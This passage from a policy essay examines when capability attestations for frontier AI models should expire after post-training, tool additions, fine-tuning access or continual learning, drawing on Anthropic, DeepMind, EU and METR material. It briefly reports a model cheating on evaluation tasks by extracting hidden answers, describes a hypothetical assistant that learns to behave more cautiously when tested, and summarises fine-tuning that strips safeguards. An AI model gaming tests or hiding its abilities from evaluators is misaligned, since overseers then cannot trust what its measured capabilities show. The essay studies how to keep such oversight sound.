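US medical device law has a broader version. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

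For an AI attestation, the evaluator could test the model at the edge of an agreed range. Suppose on 1 March the evaluator also ran the 200 tasks with four times the normal computing budget, and the model solved 34 of them. The developer could then raise the budget up to fourfold without a re-test, because the evaluator already knows roughly how the model performs with that much computing. The same approach works for a list of tools the developer expects to add.

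Testing changes in advance doesn't work for post-training, because the new weights don't exist yet, so the plan can only set a procedure. The developer might agree to use certain kinds of training data, to run benchmarks chosen by the evaluator, and to come back for a full test if a score rises by more than an agreed amount. This amounts to the EU's similarity test, with someone other than the developer setting the margin beforehand.

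Plans have two weaknesses, both of which CERRE illustrates for high-risk systems. First, providers choose how broadly to scope the initial assessment, so they have an incentive to list as many future changes as possible. An evaluator should therefore accept only changes that it has tested or can check. Second, a plan covers one product, but the risk may arise in another. In CERRE's hospital example, a system that scores patients' surgical risk gets a routine update within its plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use that score, one to advise on anaesthesia and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Although neither of these systems has been changed, both may now be working outside their validated range.

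### Who decides what is material

The most serious objection to this view is that the developer usually decides which changes are material. Judging a change material means weeks of tests, possibly an outside evaluator, and a delayed release, whereas the developer can ship a change it judges immaterial the same day. Even an honest developer will tend to judge doubtful changes immaterial.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that outsiders have limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new findings. It also finds that evaluations have mostly concentrated on standard public releases, with less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users. A change in who may do what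 with a model could easily go unassessed under those arrangements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation, or when to stop testing, means taking a position on what "safe" means, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these decisions as choices.

This problem is acute under Measure 7.6. If a developer decides that a change is material, it sends the AI Office an updated report with a changelog. If it decides that the change is not material, it sends no update. The developer must keep track of its key decisions and show them to the Office on request, but customers and insurers do not see them.

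Defenders of the view can answer that the regulator can now check. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. These powers should discourage blatant abuse, but they are less likely to catch an honest misjudgement about an update that looks minor, because the Office would first have to suspect that update.

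It would be better if the outside evaluator who already signs the attestation, rather than the developer, decided which changes are material. The evaluator knows what the secret test contained and how hard the testers tried. The developer could send it a list of *all* changes, which would take far less time to read than a re-test would take to run, so most of the saving from skipping re-tests would remain. The evaluator would have to see confidential plans, and it may hesitate to call too many changes material if the developer pays its fees. But its reputation suffers if an attestation it left in force turns out to be false.

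Routine testing would leave even less room for judgement. The code already commits developers to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they define in advance by time, training compute, user access or similar measures. If developers ran those tests on every new version, with the new tools attached, they would need a score to support any claim that an update was immaterial.

For some changes, the scores are still ambiguous and experts disagree about whether the change is material. Under the strict view, the attestation is suspended until they settle the question, whereas under this view it remains in force. If a model scores 12% against a threshold of 30%, a few weeks of unwarranted trust will probably do no harm, but a model at 27% could cross the threshold in that time.

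## The view that tests should include a margin and an end date

The third approach is to plan for change at the time of testing. The evaluator estimates how far the score could rise over the next few months, checks that the higher score would still be below the danger threshold, and signs an attestation that expires at the end of that period. Until then, nobody has to argue about whether a given update is material.

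In the 12% example, the danger threshold is 30%, so the safety margin is 18 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be about 4.5 points higher than its score, which leaves 13.5 points. Suppose similar models have gained at most 2 points a month on these tasks from post-training, new tools and better elicitation combined. The remaining margin would then last a little under seven months, so the evaluator could give an attestation dated 1 March an end date of 1 September. A model that scored 25% would get no attestation, because chance alone could account for the five-point gap.

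This approach covers changes that nobody notices, whereas the strict rule depends on somebody seeing that the system has changed, and the materiality rule depends on somebody judging the change correctly. A margin also allows for capability gains from scaffolds that outsiders build without telling anyone, and from techniques that later testers discover. The approach suits secret tests too, because readers can check the end date without seeing the questions. A fixed end date also lets evaluators schedule re-tests months ahead.

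But the calculation depends on the figure of 2 points a month, which I made up. If the true figure is 5, the attestation should end in May.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, set both a testing interval and a safety margin. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that developers would have needed to train an equally good model with older methods, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The tests were also meant to include a sixfold buffer, so that they would trigger while a model still needed six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5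 times its new effective compute to reach that capability.

A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of policy changes that the latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic couldn't confidently make such predictions with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

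The three extra days hardly matter, but Anthropic used them to improve its elicitation, and it concluded that the three-month interval was producing rushed tests. A rushed test tends to understate what a model can do, which makes the margin look bigger than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had also led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

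More can change during a longer interval, and the pace of change has also increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration occurring in April 2024. Six months at the new pace therefore covers nearly four times as much progress as three months at the old one. This is only a rough guide, because the index tracks the best model from any company, not updates to a single product.

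| Version of the policy | When Anthropic tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests at every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x in effective compute |
| October 2024 | Tests at 4x in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Informal estimates of future progress |
| July 2026 (version 3.4) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses between reports | No set size |

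When Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, it said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to specify a precise buffer. It considered the immediate risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By February 2026, it found it increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said such judgements had become more subjective than it would like. A company in that position needs a measured margin more than it did in 2023, but is less likely to get one.

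#### The schedule in version 3.4

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The next report can come six months after that, so the evidence can be about seven months old before a new report replaces it. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. Instead, it has to publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases:

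- It publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those of the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

So the schedule comes with a materiality test, which Anthropic itself applies. Both rules concern new models. If Anthropic gave an existing model a powerful new tool or opened it to fine-tuning, neither rule would clearly apply, and readers might have to wait for the next regular report. The policy does ask Anthropic either to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to track and report noteworthy changes.

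Anyone who sets an end date faces the same choice of interval, even though these reports are not attestations by an outside evaluator. Anthropic's experience suggests that three months was too short for good tests in 2024, but it doesn't establish that results stay true for six months.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind started with similar numbers. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 versions, it replaced those numbers with a promise to test regularly and relied more on what it calls an *alert threshold*, a score below the danger level which signals that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the threshold or test more often.

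An evaluator could use the same approach in the 12% example. If the next test is four months away and scores rise by up to 2 points a month, the model could gain 8 points by then. Allowing about 5 more points for chance puts the alert threshold at 17%. A model that scores 12% is below that, but one that scores 20% is above it and could reach the dangerous capability before the next test, even though it hasn't shown it yet.

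In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity risks without reaching the danger level, which a simple pass or fail would not have shown. The company thought later versions might reach that level within months and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

In April 2026, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out that developers who claim their models lack certain capabilities are also working to build those capabilities. An engineer who allows for rust on a bridge can assume that nobody is trying to make it rust. But the abilities behind covert scheming, such as long-range planning and understanding one's own situation, are close to what customers want from an AI agent, so much of the industry is working to improve them, which reduces the margin.

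This objection weakens the case for a long end date more than the case for a margin. A developer's ambitions are at least partly predictable, because it knows what it plans to train and release. An evaluator who sees those plans can use them to set the date, but one who sees only past scores has to assume that the developer will keep improving at the same rate, even if it has just decided to put ten times as much effort into the capability. This is one reason to add the conditions for early expiry that the reviewers ask for.

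### The EU code's margin and its six-month updates

The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be appropriate to the risk and must allow for the possibility that the source of the risk changes (for example, capabilities improve after the assessment), that the assessment is wrong (for example, testers failed to bring out the model's full ability), and that the safeguards fail.

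That list suits an attestation well because it separates growth from error. In the 12% example, the 4.5 points for chance cover only one kind of error. The evaluator also needs to allow for anything that 40 hours of elicitation missed, and for any later growth. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two developers can comply with very different margins.

The code also has something like an end date. Developers must update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, even if nothing has happened to undermine it. Models that pass the similarity test are exempt. A developer can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

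Industry could object that a fixed deadline produces paperwork about models whose risk hasn't changed and takes testers' time away from new ones. The exceptions largely answer this, since a developer that doesn't change its model is exempt. But they may be too broad, because a fixed date is most useful when the model is unchanged but testers have got better. Measure 7.6 covers that case only if somebody notices the improvement and decides that it is material, and a fixed date was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

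### What a sixfold margin can absorb

Suppose an evaluator has shown that a model's effective compute is a factor of six below the danger level. Then somebody finds an enhancement, such as a better scaffold, that improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The estimates in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggest that a gain of this size is realistic. The remaining margin is a factor of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2.

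A 1.2-fold margin doesn't last long. Anthropic's policy illustrates the rate of progress with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a developer's newest models would use up a sixfold margin in about ten months and a 1.2-fold margin in one month. If the rate of progress doubled, which by Anthropic's definition would mean 81-fold growth a year, the sixfold margin would last five months and the 1.2-fold margin about two weeks.

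This time limit applies to a claim about a developer's newest models, whichever they are. An attestation about one model is easier to keep valid, since nobody is repeating that model's main training run with more chips. Its margin only has to cover gains from post-training, tools and elicitation. But two enhancements worth 5x each would come to 25x if they multiplied, far more than 6x.

Gains from different techniques may not multiply. Suppose letting the model check its own work enables it to complete 20 of the tasks it had failed, and a better planner enables it to complete 25. If 15 of those tasks are the same, the two together add 30 tasks rather than 45. Gains also depend on the task. A scientific database may help a lot with questions about pathogens but not with breaking into a network, so a 5x gain on one benchmark can't simply be subtracted from a margin measured on another.

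Both of these suggest that multiplying is often too pessimistic, but model size can have the opposite effect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that help large models much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. The same may well be true of scaffolds. A weak model that hands work to copies of itself mostly makes more mistakes, while a stronger one may gain a lot. If so, an evaluator who measured the enhancement on last year's model would have set too small a margin.

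Evaluators should avoid the conversion wherever possible. If an enhancement already exists, they can attach it and run the 200 tasks again, keeping the margin for enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

### Why compute is a poor trigger

If the margin is measured in compute, it is natural to measure the re-test trigger in compute too, as Anthropic's fourfold rule does. Compute is easy to count, and the developer knows it before training starts, but it no longer tracks capability well. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A trigger that counted only operations could have missed much of that progress.

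Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about regulation, warning that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June. A lower threshold catches more models, but it doesn't help anyone tell when a model already above it has changed.

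Effective compute was supposed to solve this by also counting better algorithms, but it is hard to measure. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic gave the example of tracking a model's loss on a test set, meaning how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan's article is about using this kind of measurement, taken after the main training run, to pace AI development. He points out that the measurement doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

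Models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses after the main training run were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An evaluator who re-tested only when the loss changed would have treated o3 as if it were GPT-4o. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit based on this loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A re-test trigger based on it would create the same incentive on a smaller scale, since a developer could put off the re-test by improving its model through reinforcement learning.

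A calendar date has no such blind spot, although it can't tell a busy six months from a quiet one.

### A projection from METR

In November 2025 METR made a forecast that can be checked against later measurements. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether the model, or further development over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or let an AI system survive on its own against human opposition.

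METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected a worst case:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a spread of plausible values for the model's current time horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
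2. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR thought that most reasonable calculations would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was short of what either danger would require. It therefore judged the risk from on-trend models over the next six months to be very low. This conclusion held only if no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute broke the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure.

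#### What METR measured later

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its public list on 10 April 2026. The AI news site gentic.news gives its time horizon as about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring. That is less than half the projected worst case, so the projection held for OpenAI. If the November figure had doubled every four to seven months, the two rates METR had found in earlier data, it would have reached between four and six hours by April. The comparison is slightly inexact because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in the meantime.

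Anthropic's models were further ahead. The same site lists Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added in February, at about 12 hours. This doesn't count against METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI. But anyone who had treated 13 hours 25 minutes as a ceiling for the whole industry would have seen a competitor come close to it two months early.

The tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. In November, METR had estimated the longest time horizon its tasks could measure by combining the best result from any model on each task. This hypothetical model had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some faulty tasks, and METR considered both figures biased upwards. The projected ceiling was therefore close to the longest horizon the tasks could measure, so the tests might not have clearly shown that a model had exceeded it. In May 2026, METR added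 a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger task set.

Then, in June, about a month after the six-month window had closed, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

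| How METR treated cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| As success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of fully automating AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

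This one case supports the use of end dates. The forecast was sound for the period it covered, and the end date stopped readers from applying it to a model that nobody could measure properly. The case gives less support to margins. In November 2025 the choice of scoring rule changed the result by about 40%, and seven months later by a factor of more than twenty. Nobody can state the distance to a threshold when the measurement is that uncertain. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies justify releasing their models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't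 supply such a limit, and there is no margin to write into an attestation.

### A formula for fading confidence

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a more general way to set the date. They start from the confidence that the available evidence gives to some decision, such as continuing to use a system, and let it decay over time:

Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Confidence starts at Conf₀ at the time of the test, t₀, and decays exponentially at rate λ. The evidence needs renewing when confidence falls below τ, the level the decision requires, so the attestation lasts for ln(Conf₀ ÷ τ) ÷ λ. If confidence starts at 0.95 and decays at 5% a month, and the decision requires 0.80, the attestation lasts about three and a half months. At 2% a month, it lasts just over eight and a half months.

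Srivastava and Sah conclude that people should renew evidence at the rate it decays, not on a conventional schedule. They expect that evidence about a simple classifier in a stable setting might stay valid for years, while an AI agent in a shifting market might need new evidence within weeks. This is a fair criticism of six-month intervals, which companies and regulators seem to have chosen partly for convenience. But nobody has measured the decay rate, λ, for dangerous capabilities, and Srivastava and Sah call their formula illustrative and note that real decay is often discontinuous.

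The main problem with the formula is that it doesn't account for sudden changes. Suppose the developer in the 12% example opens fine-tuning access on 10 April, and the testers had never tried fine-tuning. The formula gives a confidence of 0.89 both the day before and the day after, even though the attestation no longer has any support as a claim about customers who fine-tune the model. The formula is also wrong in quiet periods. If nothing has changed by June, and nobody has found a better way of testing, the evidence is about as good as it was in March.

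The curve makes more sense as a description of the reader's uncertainty. If events that would void an attestation happen at random, at a steady rate λ, then e^(−λ(t − t₀)) is the probability that none has happened by time t. That probability is a reasonable basis for an end date when the reader cannot see what the developer does. Once the reader learns that fine-tuning opened on 10 April, the curve is no longer useful, and the attestation should not remain in force until a September end date.

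## How much further training and fine-tuning access change what a model can do

All three views depend on what later training does to a model. If it mainly makes the model *willing* to answer requests it used to refuse, a test that got past the refusals is still good evidence after an update. But if it adds *ability*, an update could push the 12% model past the 30% threshold.

Leading developers disagree about where a model's ability comes from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that it comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and that the other methods are "mostly harnessing" that intelligence. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, puts more weight on the reinforcement learning that follows.

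For an attestation, how hard the ability was to bring out matters more than which stage produced it. If anyone could have brought it out for $50 on 1 March, the 12% was a poor guide from the start. If it took the developer six months of further training, the 12% was a good guide for most of that time.

### Refusals, knowledge and practice

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and further training can undo the refusals without removing the knowledge. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning services to remove the safeguards of commercial models. Each job cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours, and the models' general-knowledge scores mostly stayed the same. The fine-tuning seems to have made the models more willing to answer dangerous requests rather than more capable, although general knowledge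 is only a rough proxy for dangerous ability.

Training can also teach a model a subject. The software company C3 AI has an in-house programming system that doesn't appear in public training data. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), a model that could look the material up had a pass rate of only 11% on the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. So giving the model a web browser, as in the 12% example, doesn't show what it could do after training on the right material.

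In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to success. Small improvements in reliability compound on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. This arithmetic is too simple, because real agents can repair some of their mistakes, but it shows how a model can get much better at long tasks without learning any new facts.

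#### Two claims that fail separately

If the testers on 1 March used a version of the model without refusals, a later fine-tune that only removes refusals does not weaken the claim that the model lacks the tested capability. It does void any claim that the model's safeguards will prevent misuse.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats inability and safeguards as separate arguments for a model's safety. It starts with a "pre-mitigation" model, which the developer has trained to answer every request. If that model can give meaningful help with a harmful project, the developer can no longer argue inability and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. That argument includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is on sale.

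An attestation is much weaker if it is based on the public version, which refuses some tasks. Suppose that 50 of the model's 176 failures were refusals. If the model had attempted those tasks, it might have solved as many as 24 + 50 = 74 of the 200 tasks, or 37%. It would probably have solved fewer, since it failed most of the tasks it did attempt, but the evaluator can't rule out a score above the threshold. The evaluator can address this by re-running those 50 tasks on a version that doesn't refuse, or by counting every refusal as a success.

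### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2024 METR tried to separate what OpenAI's post-training had added to GPT-4 from what better scaffolds could add afterwards. It gave a series of agents built on GPT-4 195 moderately easy tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model (the model after pretraining), and including it would have mixed up the two effects.

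With the same simple scaffold, the base model solved about 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved about 30%. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced agent. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a system for choosing between possible actions raised the score to 38%, but this 8-point gain could have been due to chance.

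METR probably overestimated the first gain, because it spent only a day or two getting the raw model to behave like an agent. That gain also matters little for most attestations, since evaluators rarely sign a statement about a raw model alone. They need to know how much further training adds to a model that can already follow instructions and use tools. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make such a model dramatically more capable. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's customer interface, which at the time didn't offer reinforcement learning.

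### More reinforcement learning on a similar base

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, which shows how much training after pretraining could still improve a model. According to the figures from Kaplan's article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), o1 also had about the same loss and scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model by this measure, with a loss of 0.876 against about 0.904 for GPT-4o, but it scored only 137, so more reinforcement learning raised scores on this index more than a better base model did.

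Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The name "3.6" is unofficial, because Anthropic sold that update as Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. A reader who checked only the model name on an attestation would therefore have missed the gain from 130 to 133.

The figures are a reason not to assume that an update is minor just because it involved no new pretraining. However, equal losses don't prove that two models share a base, and nobody can convert points on a general index into a score on a secret biology test.

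An update may also involve new pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. When base models improve that quickly, developers have more reason to replace them, so an evaluator should ask whether the next version uses a new base model.

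#### Does practice add ability or sharpen it?

To test whether reinforcement learning adds ability, researchers compare a model's results over many attempts. A model that gets a task right in 2% of attempts will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. If training then raises its success rate to 60%, it has *sharpened* an ability that was already there. A new ability would let the model solve tasks that it couldn't solve in 128 attempts before training.

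*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers. Some find that reinforcement learning genuinely enhances the base model, while others find that it mostly sharpens what the model can already do. The paper also proves that when training can check only whether the final answer is right, significantly improving on the base model may take exponentially many checks in the worst case. The intuition is that a model that almost never gets a task right gives the training almost nothing to reward. This worst-case result is only weak evidence of how many checks training typically needs.

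Both groups may be right about the tasks they studied. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning added ability when pretraining had not already covered the tasks heavily and the practice tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining tends to cover standard maths and coding problems heavily, which would explain why studies that used them found only sharpening.

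Dangerous capabilities could easily meet both conditions. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of their pretraining data, so coverage may be thin, and a model that solves 12% of a set of tasks is probably close to solving some of the others.

Sharpening alone can be dangerous too. A hacker can often try 128 times, because it is usually obvious when a break-in works. But somebody following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that it was wrong. To them, a model that gets the protocol right most of the time is far more useful than one that gets it right once in 50 attempts, even if a researcher would say the two have the same underlying ability.

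#### From two points to forty

Measured gains vary too much for a single rule of thumb. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports gains at the low end. It applied reinforcement learning to small models that had already learned from examples how to find things on a computer screen, and the smaller model's average score rose from 68.4 to 70.0. Models that started out stronger gained less because they had fewer errors left to fix.

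In *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), the accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B rose from 12.84% to 54.17% after a further round of reinforcement learning. Part of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected form. Still, another model in the same experiment rose from 23% to 51%.

Evaluators sign inability claims only about models with low scores, and those models have a lot of room to improve. So the 12% model may resemble Qwen3-14B more than it resembles the screen-reading models. The secret tasks are presumably harder to train on, though, because checking an answer may require an expert or a laboratory.

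### What customers can add

Customers fine-tune a model to make it better at one job, and they often succeed. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets them train models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters on the company's computers. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a small model whose accuracy at using tools rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with standard fine-tuning, and to 70.6% with a newer method. Both gains are larger than the 18-point margin in the 12% example.

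Customers no longer need much skill to fine-tune a model, either. In November 2026 the company's Inkling 2 Small model fine-tuned a much smaller model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own errors. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), the job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the smaller model's prediction error by about 15% on data it hadn't seen.

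Both examples come from a company describing its own products, and both use small models and involve nothing dangerous. A frontier model may gain less from the same treatment because its original training covered more. So the effect of customer fine-tuning on a secret test of a dangerous capability is uncertain by tens of percentage points, which is more than most margins allow for.

Fine-tuning a model for some tasks can also make it worse at others. Lorica reports that light fine-tuning at Thomson Reuters improved performance on the company's target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. A version that has become better at designing pathogens could therefore score lower on a general benchmark, and a check that uses only general benchmarks would pass it. This is a good reason for the EU's similarity test to require risk-specific benchmarks as well.

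Developers can aim their own post-training just as narrowly. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer who knows what kind of task is in a test can easily raise a model's score by producing or buying training data for similar tasks. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but the developer still knows that an evaluator of biological risks will ask about biology. If the developer then trains the model heavily on biology, the old 12% is no longer good evidence, whether the new score would reflect real skill or only practice at that type of question.

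### Opening access is an event of its own

Opening fine-tuning access matters even before any customer uses it, because customers can then create new versions of the model without any decision by the developer, and nobody has tested those versions for dangerous capabilities.

Fine-tuned versions of a model can accumulate quickly. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can keep training a model they have already tuned. Each job creates a new version under the same parent model by default. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) reported in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of the two models on Microsoft's platform. An evaluator who needs three weeks for each test can't test hundreds of versions.

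A developer that keeps the fine-tuned weights on its own computers can test suspicious versions, restrict who can fine-tune the model, and shut a version down. Fine-tuning access should therefore limit the attestation to the original model rather than void it. The developer loses this control if it releases the weights for download.

#### Closing access again

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed access to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. Closing access doesn't immediately restore an attestation, because remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tuned versions keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

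For GPT-4.1, that comes eight days later, on 14 January. But a partner may follow a different timetable. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers, and it had already promised to keep their fine-tuned versions running after the model's retirement. An attestation limited by fine-tuning access should stay limited until every company that hosts the model has stopped new fine-tuning and switched off existing fine-tuned versions.

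The newest models may not be affected. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini could be fine-tuned by then. An evaluator therefore has to check fine-tuning access for each model, rather than the company's general policy.

#### Testing the access before it opens

An evaluator can remove the limit by fine-tuning the model during the test at least as well as a determined customer could. This may be affordable, since twenty different attempts at $426 a run would cost about $8,500. Fine-tuning a frontier model would cost more than in that example, and the evaluator would also have to pay for experts and for re-running the tasks.

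Suppose the best of the twenty versions solves 38 of the 200 tasks, or 19%. The developer could then give access to customers with similar budgets, and the attestation would still support a claim that these customers can't get the model past 30%. It wouldn't cover a customer who spends a hundred times as much or has far better data. The attestation should therefore state the testers' budget and the general kind of data they used, which the evaluator can disclose without revealing the questions.

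### Models that keep learning in use

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay fixed between updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change while people use them, which researchers call continual learning. A chatbot that remembers a user's name by looking it up doesn't count, because its weights stay the same. As of January 2026, frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale.

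Oxford AIGI imagines a coding assistant that learns from every suggestion its users accept or reject. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting such vulnerabilities. Other users push back when it refuses, often for legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may even learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months the assistant is a different model from the one evaluators tested, although nobody decided to update it.

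An attestation of a model that keeps learning during use can cover only a snapshot, meaning a copy of its weights at a particular moment. Once the model learns something new, perhaps nobody uses that copy any more. If each customer's model learns separately, there are as many versions as customers. A malicious user who can teach the model by talking to it has a form of fine-tuning access, even if the developer doesn't call it that.

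Oxford AIGI's suggestions include detailed logs of what the model has learned and "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation if the model moved too far from its tested state. A bound on scores in short, relevant tests would be better than a bound on changes to the weights. The size of a weight change would be a poor guide to risk, because a large change may only improve the model's French while a small one may make it better at biology.

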